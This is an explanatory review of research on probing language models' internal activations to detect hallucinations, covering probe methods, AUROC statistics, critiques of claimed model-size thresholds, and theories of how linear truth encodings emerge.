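# How model size and instruction tuning change where signs of hallucination appear inside language models

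## How researchers look for signs of hallucination inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It answers factual questions by prediction too, and sometimes the answer is fluent and wrong. Researchers call this a hallucination. Since about 2022, some have looked for signs of hallucination in the numbers the network computes while it works, as well as in the finished text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes some of those numbers as input and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Probes do better than chance on many open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Their accuracy and the places in the network where researchers have to look vary from model to model, probably in part because models differ in size and in the training they received after learning to predict text.

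### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Most probes take as input an activation from this stream, which is its value at one layer and one token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

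GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 12 layers, each of which represents a token as a vector of 768 numbers. LLaMA-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) padded or cut each LLaMA-2-7B answer to 96 tokens and saved its full set of vectors, which took about 25 megabytes per answer. They also point out that the model computes these vectors before it emits the token they lead to. A probe can therefore run at the last token of the prompt, called position zero, before any of the answer exists.

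A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Given a trivia question, it may continue with the answer or with more trivia questions, since both are plausible text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, producing an instruct model, the kind behind chat assistants. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. Post-training means all training after the next-token stage. It normally doesn't change the number of layers or the length of the vectors, so a researcher can run the same experiment on a base model and its instruct version and compare the results layer by layer. Comparing a base model from one family with an instruct model from another gives much weaker evidence about the effects of post-training, because the architecture and training text also differ.

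### One experiment, step by step

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran a typical probing experiment on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so it would give the same answer each time it was asked the same question.

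Next they marked an answer as right if it exactly matched an accepted one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. This method takes little compute and is reproducible, but it is a little crude. It counts a correct answer in unexpected wording as a hallucination, and this would happen more often to an instruct model that tends to reply in whole sentences than to a terse base model. Salehmohamed and colleagues instead looked for an accepted answer anywhere in the response, then compared meanings with a similarity score. Separately, they had a second language model judge whether the source passage supported the response, and they trained their probes on those judgments, which contain errors of their own. With either method, the probe learns to predict the marks, including the mistaken ones.

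Then came the recording. Roy and colleagues saved the residual stream at position zero and at the next four positions. Take one layer and one position, and each question now has a vector x and a mark, say 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its own weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the total to a value p between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones, with the heaviest penalty on confident mistakes. The language model doesn't change during fitting. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a truth direction when it separates true statements from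 false ones, or right answers from wrong ones.

The probe must be tested on fresh questions because a perfect score on the training questions is uninformative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the experiment, x has 3,584 numbers, while the probe trains on only 400 questions. With that imbalance, a linear probe can almost always separate the training questions perfectly, even if the marks are assigned at random. Roy and colleagues split the questions into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. To make memorising harder, they penalised large weights and compressed each vector to between 97 and 184 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They recomputed those directions in each round from the four training parts alone, so that the probe was not trained with any information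 about the test questions.

The usual test score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Here are five invented test questions with invented probe scores:

| Question | Model's answer | Mark | Probe's score for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Sydney | wrong | 0.81 |
| Largest moon of Saturn? | Titan | right | 0.62 |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 1859 | wrong | 0.46 |
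| Chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | right | 0.35 |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | right | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The Sydney answer scores above all three right answers, so three pairs are in the correct order. The Suez answer scores above tungsten and *Middlemarch* but below Titan, which adds two more. With five of the six pairs in the correct order, the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

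Accuracy would be a misleading way to judge a detector. GPT-2 Small answered only 13.2% of Roy and colleagues' questions correctly, so a detector that flagged every answer would be accurate 86.8% of the time. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score. However, AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, even though the predicted probabilities would be half as large.

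### Existence, layer and token

Whether a model carries a signal of hallucination is a separate question from which layer and which token carry it most strongly. Papers on probing often lead with one AUROC per model, and readers tend to take that number as the answer to all three questions. A probe on the last layer may miss a clear signal in the middle layers, and two models with the same best score may reach it at different points in the answer.

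A probe's score is evidence of a signal only if it beats chance by more than noise would explain, and picking the best of many probes inflates the score. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so testing five token positions at each layer gives 140 possible probes. With 500 answers, half of them wrong, the AUROC of a useless probe would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.026. The best of 140 independent useless probes would then score about 0.57. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers hold much the same information, but it isn't zero. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids this problem, and *LUMOS* (2026) makes the choice on a separate development set. Roy and colleagues report each model's best AUROC across the five positions, at the best layer, and a figure chosen this way tends to be too high.

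Researchers find the strongest layer by holding the token fixed and comparing layers, and the strongest token by holding the layer fixed and comparing tokens. Small differences mean little in either comparison. With 500 questions, for example, a gap of 0.02 between two layers could easily disappear if the test were repeated with new questions. The choice of token can also change what the probe picks up. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took their vectors at the full stop that ends a statement. When they used the last word instead, one token earlier, the vectors sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or not.

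### What the probe learns to predict

The training labels can also mean different things. Some probes learn whether a statement the model reads, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam," is true. Marks and Tegmark study only this kind of truth, and they explicitly exclude question answering because, under their definition, a question followed by "France" has no truth value. Other probes, including those trained by Roy and colleagues, learn whether the answer the model is about to give will be correct. A model could be good at sorting true statements from false ones and still show little sign, before it answers, that its recall will fail.

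Other probes test whether a model is familiar with an entity, such as a person or a film. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside models that separate known from unknown entities. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, explain why familiarity isn't enough to predict errors. For 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data, about half, Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, could recall at least one attribute and failed on at least one other, so familiarity with those entities can't determine whether a given answer will be right.

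Tamoyan and colleagues try to predict whether a model will recall a single fact, but they label facts by how highly the model ranks the correct answer's tokens, not by checking its answer. They count a token as known if it is among the model's 500 most probable tokens at that point, and as forgotten if it is in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A fact is "known" if more of its tokens are known than forgotten, so a model can "know" a fact and still output something else. Telling these two extremes apart is also probably easier than telling a right answer from a near miss, so their AUROCs aren't directly comparable with those of Roy and colleagues.

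### Where the idea came from

Probing predates the interest in hallucination, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic moved from predicting grammar to predicting whether a model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters to predict, at the last token of the question, the chance of answering correctly. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. After training on trivia alone, it reached 0.606 on a task of completing passages. On tasks outside the training data, the AUROC generally rose with model size. The training adjusted the whole model, so this was not yet a probe in the present sense. A high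 score therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own errors, but not that the prediction was already present inside the model before this training.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, left the model frozen and also did without marks. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ adding up to about 1. Since 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy that trivially, they added a second term that pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The quantity to minimise, averaged over questions, is

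[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for taking the answer from the model's output probabilities, corrected for bias. A logistic regression trained on labeled examples reached 83.7%. The lowest result, 61.7%, came from GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the word-by-word design of today's chat models.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements, some supplied by the researchers and some generated by the model. The classifier was a small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units according to the re-implementation in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), although some later papers, including Roy and colleagues', describe it as linear. The difference matters because a flexible probe can memorise its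 training labels. Belinkov describes a check in which researchers shuffle the labels and see whether the probe still scores well. Linear probes tend to fail this test, as they should, but non-linear ones often succeed. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) replicated the original results on the same data and found the same ranking of layers. It also found LLaMA-2-7B ahead of OPT-6.7B on every topic, although the two models are almost the same size. The probes generalised poorly, however. Marks and Tegmark cite earlier critics who found that they failed on statements containing the word "not".

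Marks and Tegmark responded by testing simpler statements on three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The effect of size was clearest for statements comparing numbers. In the 7B model, the internal representations of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one kind would label the other backwards. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Probes also carried over to new topics better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, a probe trained only on number comparisons labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Their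 results support a trend within one model family but don't establish a size threshold. They also concern the truth of simple statements that the model reads, which leaves open how size affects the warning signs of a wrong answer.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov argues that because the model and the probe are trained separately, a good score shows only that the information is present in the activations. He cites an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some property, so the model had no reason to track it, yet a probe could still learn to predict that property from the model's activations. Roy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own probes may respond to a confident style that happens to accompany correct trivia answers. To find out whether the model relies on the information, researchers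 have to change the activations, for instance by steering, which means adding a vector to them during generation and observing how the answer changes.

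## Whether small models carry the signal at all

Two studies conclude that a language model must reach a certain size before a probe can find signs of hallucination in it. Roy and colleagues put the minimum at about 400 million parameters and advise against probe-based monitoring of anything smaller. Tamoyan and colleagues found almost no signal in a model with 70 million parameters and a strong one in a model with 1.4 billion. If they are right, probes won't work on some of the small models that run on phones and other devices. But neither study has the data to locate a threshold, and two other groups found a clear signal in models of about 125 million parameters when the researchers supplied the answers.

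### Seven models and 552 questions

Roy and colleagues probed two GPT-2 models from OpenAI, four Pythia models, and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia at many sizes on the same text so that researchers could study the effect of size with little else changing. Six of the seven models are base models, but the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, is an instruct model, so it differs from the others in post-training as well as size.

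They followed the procedure in the previous section, training a logistic regression on four-fifths of the questions in each of five rounds. In each round they chose the penalty on large weights from five candidate values. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network raised the AUROCs by only about 0.01, so a more flexible probe would not have improved the small models' scores much.

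The number of questions is less clear. The first version of the paper describes 552, made up of 500 from TriviaQA, 32 simple facts and 20 questions about people's lives. The revised version describes 500 TriviaQA questions and moves the other two sets to an appendix, but its accuracies and probe AUROCs are the same as before. For example, it still gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy as 13.2%, which is the figure for all 552 questions. On TriviaQA alone it was 11.8%. The AUROCs therefore almost certainly come from all 552 too.

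| Model | Parameters | Right answers out of 552 | AUROC at position zero | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 73 (13.2%) | 0.619 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 53 (9.6%) | 0.481 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 116 (21.0%) | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 184 (33.3%) | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 162 (29.3%) | 0.658 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 242 (43.8%) | 0.603 | 0.660 |
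| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 354 (64.1%) | 0.630 | 0.671 |

Roy and colleagues conclude from these results that models below 400 million parameters score near chance at every position, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, and that no reliable signal exists at that scale. The table doesn't fit this conclusion very well. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the study, has a best AUROC of 0.677, which is higher than the 0.660 and 0.671 of the two 7B models. If 0.677 is near chance, then so are the 7B scores, and the signal would have to disappear again somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

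They also count Pythia-410M among the three models "below 400M". Without it, the claim is based on two models, and only one of them, Pythia-160M, scores close to 0.5.

The paper's significance tests also don't show whether small models carry the signal. The p-values for the three small models are above 0.59, but the tests compare position zero with position four, so they can only detect a change in the signal during the answer. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 at every position would also show no significant difference.

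### How much of this is noise

GPT-2 Small gave only 73 right answers, so its AUROC depends heavily on how the probe happened to rank those 73. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A from the number of right answers m and wrong answers n:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

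Q₁ approximates the chance that the probe ranks two random right answers correctly against the same wrong answer. Q₂ approximates the chance that it ranks one right answer correctly against two random wrong ones. The formula needs both because the pairs share answers, so a single oddly scored right answer can be misranked against all 479 wrong ones.

At position zero, GPT-2 Small has A = 0.619, m = 73 and n = 479. Then Q₁ = 0.448, Q₂ = 0.473 and SE² = 48.0 / 34,967 = 0.00137, so the standard error is 0.037. The 95% interval is 0.619 ± 1.96 × 0.037, roughly 0.55 to 0.69, which excludes chance. It also contains the position-zero scores of all four models above one billion parameters, so the data give no reason to think that GPT-2 Small carries a weaker signal than they do.

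For Pythia-160M, with 53 right answers and an AUROC of 0.481, the standard error is 0.041 and the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.56. This result is compatible with chance, but it doesn't rule out a weak signal. The true intervals are probably a little wider, because the formula assumes one fixed probe and Roy and colleagues trained five on overlapping sets of questions.

The two smallest models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, both have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, but their position-zero scores differ by 0.138, about two and a half standard errors. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B differ by only 0.016, well within the noise, although Pythia-6.9B is nearly sixty times the size. Training text, or something else that varies between model families, seems to explain Pythia-160M's low score better than size does. But seven models make 21 pairs, so one gap this large is not strong evidence.

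Each model's best AUROC is the highest of many, so chance may have raised it. GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and five positions give 60 candidate probes. If all 60 were useless and independent, the best would score about 0.58 on average and would pass 0.62 about one time in 40. Picking the best probe has therefore probably raised GPT-2 Small's score of 0.677, but it can't explain all of the signal. Pythia-160M's best score of 0.583 is slightly below what the best of 60 useless probes would be expected to reach with only 53 right answers.

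The two AUROC columns are also hard to reconcile. In the first version, the best-layer search at position zero gave 0.677 for GPT-2 Small, at layer 1 of 12, but the position-by-position results give 0.619 for the same position. The lower figure presumably comes from another layer and is probably the safer estimate. Because the best layer is so close to the input, the probe may be detecting the wording of the question more than any attempt to recall the answer.

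Small models also answer few questions correctly, so the probe has few right answers to learn from. For Pythia-160M, each round of training included about 42 right answers, while the compressed vectors had between 97 and 184 numbers. Pythia-1.4B supplied about 147 right answers per round. We would therefore expect a weaker probe for Pythia-160M even if the two models carried equally strong signals. To separate the effect of having fewer right answers from that of a weaker signal, researchers could discard right answers from the larger model until only 53 remained and see how far the probe's AUROC fell.

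### What the easy questions contribute

The 52 extra questions create a different problem because they are much easier than the TriviaQA questions. Pythia-410M answered 17.4% of the trivia questions correctly, but 56.3% of the simple facts and 55.0% of the questions about people. A probe could therefore beat chance by detecting which set a question came from, even if it picked up nothing about whether the model can answer that particular question.

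The published accuracies are enough to work out how much this could matter. Of Pythia-410M's 116 right answers, 29 (25.0%) came from the two easy sets. Of its 436 wrong answers, 23 (5.3%) did. Imagine a detector that rates every trivia question as risky and every easy question as safe. With ties counting as half, its AUROC is

0.5 + (0.250 − 0.053) / 2 = 0.60

The same calculation for all seven models gives the last column below.

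| Model | AUROC at position zero | Approximate 95% interval | AUROC from the question set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.40–0.56 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.56 |

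Pythia-6.9B's probe did barely better than this crude rule. GPT-2 Small's probe beat it by about 0.06 and Qwen2.5-7B's by about 0.07, but the intervals are too wide for such differences to mean much. The results don't prove that the probes learned the shortcut, and Pythia-160M's evidently did not. Still, the probes' lead over the rule doesn't grow with model size, and their improvement from the smallest models to those around 1.5 billion parameters shrinks after accounting for the rule's own improvement.

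Roy and colleagues report that the pattern across positions held within each of the three sets. This can't be right for every combination of model and set, because Pythia-1.4B answered all 20 questions about people correctly, which leaves no wrong answers to detect. The revision excludes that combination from the main analysis.

### Known and forgotten facts

Tamoyan and colleagues had far more data. They started with 1,000 entities in each of four categories (football players, films, cities and songs), took facts about them from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each fact into an unfinished statement such as "The director of the movie Inception is". This gave 14,648 labelled facts for Gemma 2 2B, and they used 70% of them for training. Their probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the statement, before the model produces the answer.

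The labels depend on where each model ranks the correct answer's tokens. A rank in the top 500 counts as known, and one in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary counts as forgotten. If all the tokens fall between the two bands, the fact gets no label, so the probe is never tested on it.

| Model | Test AUROC | Probe's accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
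| Pythia-1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 |

Tamoyan and colleagues conclude from the Pythia results that a model must reach a minimum size for the signal to appear, and that larger models develop more robust representations of it. They base the second conclusion on the gain over the baseline, which rises with each step up in size. The baseline scores match those of a detector that always guesses the more common label, although the paper calls the baseline random and a coin toss would score 0.5. Pythia-12B, for instance, has 0.46 known facts for every forgotten one, so always guessing "forgotten" would be right about 68% of the time.

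That baseline falls from 0.822 to 0.674 as the models grow, because larger models have more known facts, which makes the two labels more even. The probe's accuracy also drops, from 0.831 at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.794 at 12 billion, so its gain over the baseline increases only because the baseline drops faster.

A falling baseline can produce such a rise even when the signal stays the same. Suppose a detector has a constant AUROC of 0.85 and the best possible cut-off, and its scores for known and forgotten facts follow two bell curves of equal width. It would gain about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 over the baselines of the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models. The real gains were 0.028, 0.081 and 0.120. The changing mix of labels could therefore explain the whole trend above 1.4 billion parameters. The measured AUROCs are consistent with this, since they stay between 0.842 and 0.857 and show no trend.

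The zero gain at 70 million parameters is also weak evidence that the smallest model fails to encode the signal, though Tamoyan and colleagues take it as an indication of this. When 82% of facts have the same label, a detector should guess the other label only when the evidence for it is very strong. On the same bell-curve assumption, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 would gain less than 0.001. The AUROC of 0.551 is better evidence for their claim because it is low by any standard, but it may still be above chance. If Pythia-70M's test set had about 4,400 facts, like Gemma 2 2B's, the standard error would be near 0.012, and 0.551 would be about four standard errors above 0.5. A little of that difference could come from simply learning that birthplaces are harder to recall than release years.

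The study found a large difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B, but it tested no models between them, and the larger is twenty times the size of the smaller. If the AUROC rose steadily with each doubling in size, it would be about 0.63 at 160 million parameters and 0.72 at 410 million. The two measured values are equally consistent with an AUROC that stays near 0.55 up to some size and then jumps. Gemma 2 2B also has a higher AUROC than Pythia-12B, so parameter count alone does not explain the differences between models.

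### Why Pythia-6.9B gets two very different scores

Pythia-6.9B appears in both studies, and both use linear probes that can take their input before the first token of the answer. Tamoyan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.857 for it, one of the clearer signals among the small open models in their results. Roy and colleagues report 0.603 at position zero and 0.660 at best, which is among the weakest in theirs.

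Much of the gap probably comes from the labels, because leaving out the middle cases makes a detector look better. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.4 with how well a model knows a fact, and both follow bell curves. If researchers split the facts into a better-known half and a less-known half, the probe's AUROC is about 0.68. If they keep only the best-known fifth and the least-known fifth, it rises to about 0.80 with the same model and probe. Tamoyan and colleagues keep the extremes, while Roy and colleagues use exact matching and keep every case, including near misses where the model gave a name similar to the right one.

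The tasks differ as well. The Wikidata statements follow a few fixed templates, with four relations for each type of entity, so a probe can learn what a well-known film or an obscure song looks like from thousands of similar examples. TriviaQA questions vary in wording and cover history, science, sport and many other subjects, and the probe trained on only about 400 of them in each round. The two scores don't contradict each other, but 0.857 is not the chance of ranking a real wrong answer above a real right one.

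The two studies measure different things, so the overlap between their ranges for the threshold is not independent confirmation. The lack of a signal at 70 million parameters on the Wikidata task implies little about trivia at 160 million, and vice versa.

### Other results below one billion parameters

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 models, including the same GPT-2 Small, which they list at 124 million parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The model read a question followed by one of these answers, and the probe used the residual stream at the last token. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a question used in training.

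GPT-2 Small reached an AUROC of 0.80, and the GPT-2 versions with 355 and 774 million parameters both reached 0.84. The eight models from 1 to 14 billion parameters scored higher, between 0.91 and 0.97, but 0.80 is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Cho and colleagues report that the GPT-2 Small result also persisted after checks for answer length and other surface features.

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, found much the same in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Their probe reached 0.754 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.888 for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 0.898 for LLaMA 3-8B. They tested on 150 of 600 examples and picked the best layer using those same 150, which makes the figure a bit too high. If the 150 were split evenly between the two classes, the confidence interval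 would be about 0.68 to 0.83. Six neighbouring layers all scored above 0.72, so the result isn't explained by one lucky layer.

The strongest evidence that AUROC rises gradually with model size comes from Lee, Seo and Lim (2026). *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports a rise in every one of the five model families they tested, which included 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On three collections of paired right and wrong answers, models below 2 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.91, and LLaMA-3.1-70B scored close to 0.98. Cho and colleagues found a less consistent pattern, with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA at 0.97 and the 8-billion one at 0.92. Neither study found a size at which the signal suddenly appeared, though Lee and colleagues' smallest model is above the 400 million parameters in dispute.

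All three studies supplied the answers, so they provide only limited evidence about Roy and colleagues' claim. Recognising that "Sydney" is a bad answer after reading it is a different task from predicting, before any answer exists, that the model will get the capital of Australia wrong. Lee and colleagues ran a small test of the difference with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers to TruthfulQA. The direction that separated right from wrong supplied answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 when applied to text the model had generated. The directions for supplied and generated text were nearly at right angles. Some other direction may well separate the model's own right and wrong answers, but a high score on supplied answers does not guarantee this.

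These results refute the claim that models below 400 million parameters contain no activation-level signal related to hallucination. Such models may still lack a signal that predicts their mistakes before they make them.

Cho and colleagues tested a very simple detector on GPT-2 Small. It compares each activation with the average for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 with five labelled examples to 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. The model was the same each time, so the number of labelled examples alone moved the result from what Roy and colleagues would call near chance to clearly useful. Roy and colleagues used a different task, so the numbers won't carry over exactly, but a probe that learns from 42 right answers could easily miss a signal that a few hundred would reveal.

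There is much less evidence about small models' own errors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers four sizes of Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its best detector, adapted from a method for spotting inputs unlike the training data, had an AUROC of 0.589 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.596 with 1.7 billion, 0.639 with 4 billion and 0.669 with 8 billion. Detection was weak in the smallest model and improved gradually with size, with no obvious gap between the two smallest models. A trained probe might do better at every size.

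A small model can also detect hallucinations in text that other models wrote. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), a detector using the activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an AUROC of 0.825 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from source documents. This was higher than the AUROCs for four larger models, including LLaMA-3-8B. All the models tested were within 2.3 percentage points of each other, although the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. The detector can compare each answer with its source document, so the small model doesn't need to have memorised the facts. The result is therefore little evidence about factual recall, but it is evidence against the idea that half a billion parameters is too few for this kind of information to be linearly readable.

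### Size or family

In the studies that favour a threshold, the models with no clear signal are Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, which belong to the same family and were trained on the same text. GPT-2 Small and OPT-125M are both smaller than Pythia-160M by their usual parameter counts, yet each gives a clear signal on supplied answers. GPT-2 Small also gives a weak signal on its own trivia answers. Anyone proposing a general minimum size for language models would have to explain these exceptions, though there could still be a minimum for Pythia alone.

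The evidence for a gradual rise also mixes the effect of size with that of model family. Cho and colleagues' three models below one billion parameters are all GPT-2 models from 2019, while the eight above it are all from newer families trained on far more text. The rise from 0.84 to 0.91 between GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-1.5B may be due as much to the five years between them as to the extra parameters. Families also differ when their models are closer in size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on a Llama model beat a majority guess by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on, and kept most of that lead on other datasets. The corresponding probe on a Qwen model was almost flat.

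The signal might also weaken in very small models because they store fewer facts, so guesses make up a larger share of their right answers. Pythia-160M got 44 of 500 trivia questions right, and some of those may have been guesses, such as naming a famous author for a question about a novel. Lucky and unlucky guesses probably look much alike inside the model, which would leave less for a probe to find. On this account, the signal would depend on how often a model recalls the answer rather than on a minimum model size. Recall varies with the questions as well as the model, so easier questions would bring the signal back. Nobody in these studies has tested this by giving a small model several hundred questions at a level where it gets half of them right.

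The Pythia models would be well suited to testing for a size threshold, since they come in several sizes between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers would need to label answers the same way for every model and use the same number of right and wrong answers for each. If the AUROC still stayed at 0.5 up to a certain size and then rose sharply, the case for a threshold would be much stronger than it is now.

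For now, Roy and colleagues' practical advice has more support than their explanation for it. A detector with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.68 would raise many false alarms, so it would be unwise to rely on one to monitor GPT-2 Small. The same caution applies to the larger Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where their probes did no better.

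## How training and size shape the signal

A base model learns from text that isn't labelled true or false, and it is trained only to predict the next token. If a signal separating true statements from false ones forms anyway, it presumably helps with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it helps because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopaedia to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

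Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for evidence in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of pairs, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. This is weak support, because the annotations record whether the text presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" contains a false event but may be a true sentence. The count therefore shows that denials cluster, which isn't quite the same as falsehoods clustering. Most of the case for the hypothesis comes from the models they trained.

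### What a model gains by tracking truth

The artificial training text consists of four-token examples, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from the set of all attributes, A. "True" means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in training.

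Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores whether y was correct when it predicts y′. Its best prediction is

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

with a probability of (1 − ρ) / |A| for each of the other attributes, where |A| is the number of attributes. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that does check y can be certain of y′ after a correct attribute, for a loss of 0, and can spread its prediction evenly after a wrong one, for a loss of log |A|. When |A| is large, checking y lowers the average loss by

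H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

If ρ = 0.99 and there are 512 attributes, the model that ignores y has a loss of about 15.6 bits on a false example, and the model that checks y has a loss of 9 bits. Checking y therefore reduces the loss by 6.6 bits on false examples, which are 1% of all examples. It also reduces the loss very slightly on each true example, so the average reduction is about 0.08 bits. The average reduction is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are false.

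### How the separation becomes linear

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Here the layer simply averages over the tokens so far. At any token that comes after both x and y, their joint contribution to the residual stream is proportional to

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

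Here e(x) is the direction that represents the subject x as an input, u(y) is the direction that makes y more probable as an output, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. The four coefficients are positive. The subject token contributes the first and third terms, which subtract the subject and add its correct attribute. The attribute token contributes the other two, which do the reverse. If y is correct, then g⁻¹(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the two contributions largely cancel. For any wrong y,

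|ζ(x, g(x))|² = |ζ(x, y)|² − 2α₁α₂ − 2β₁β₂

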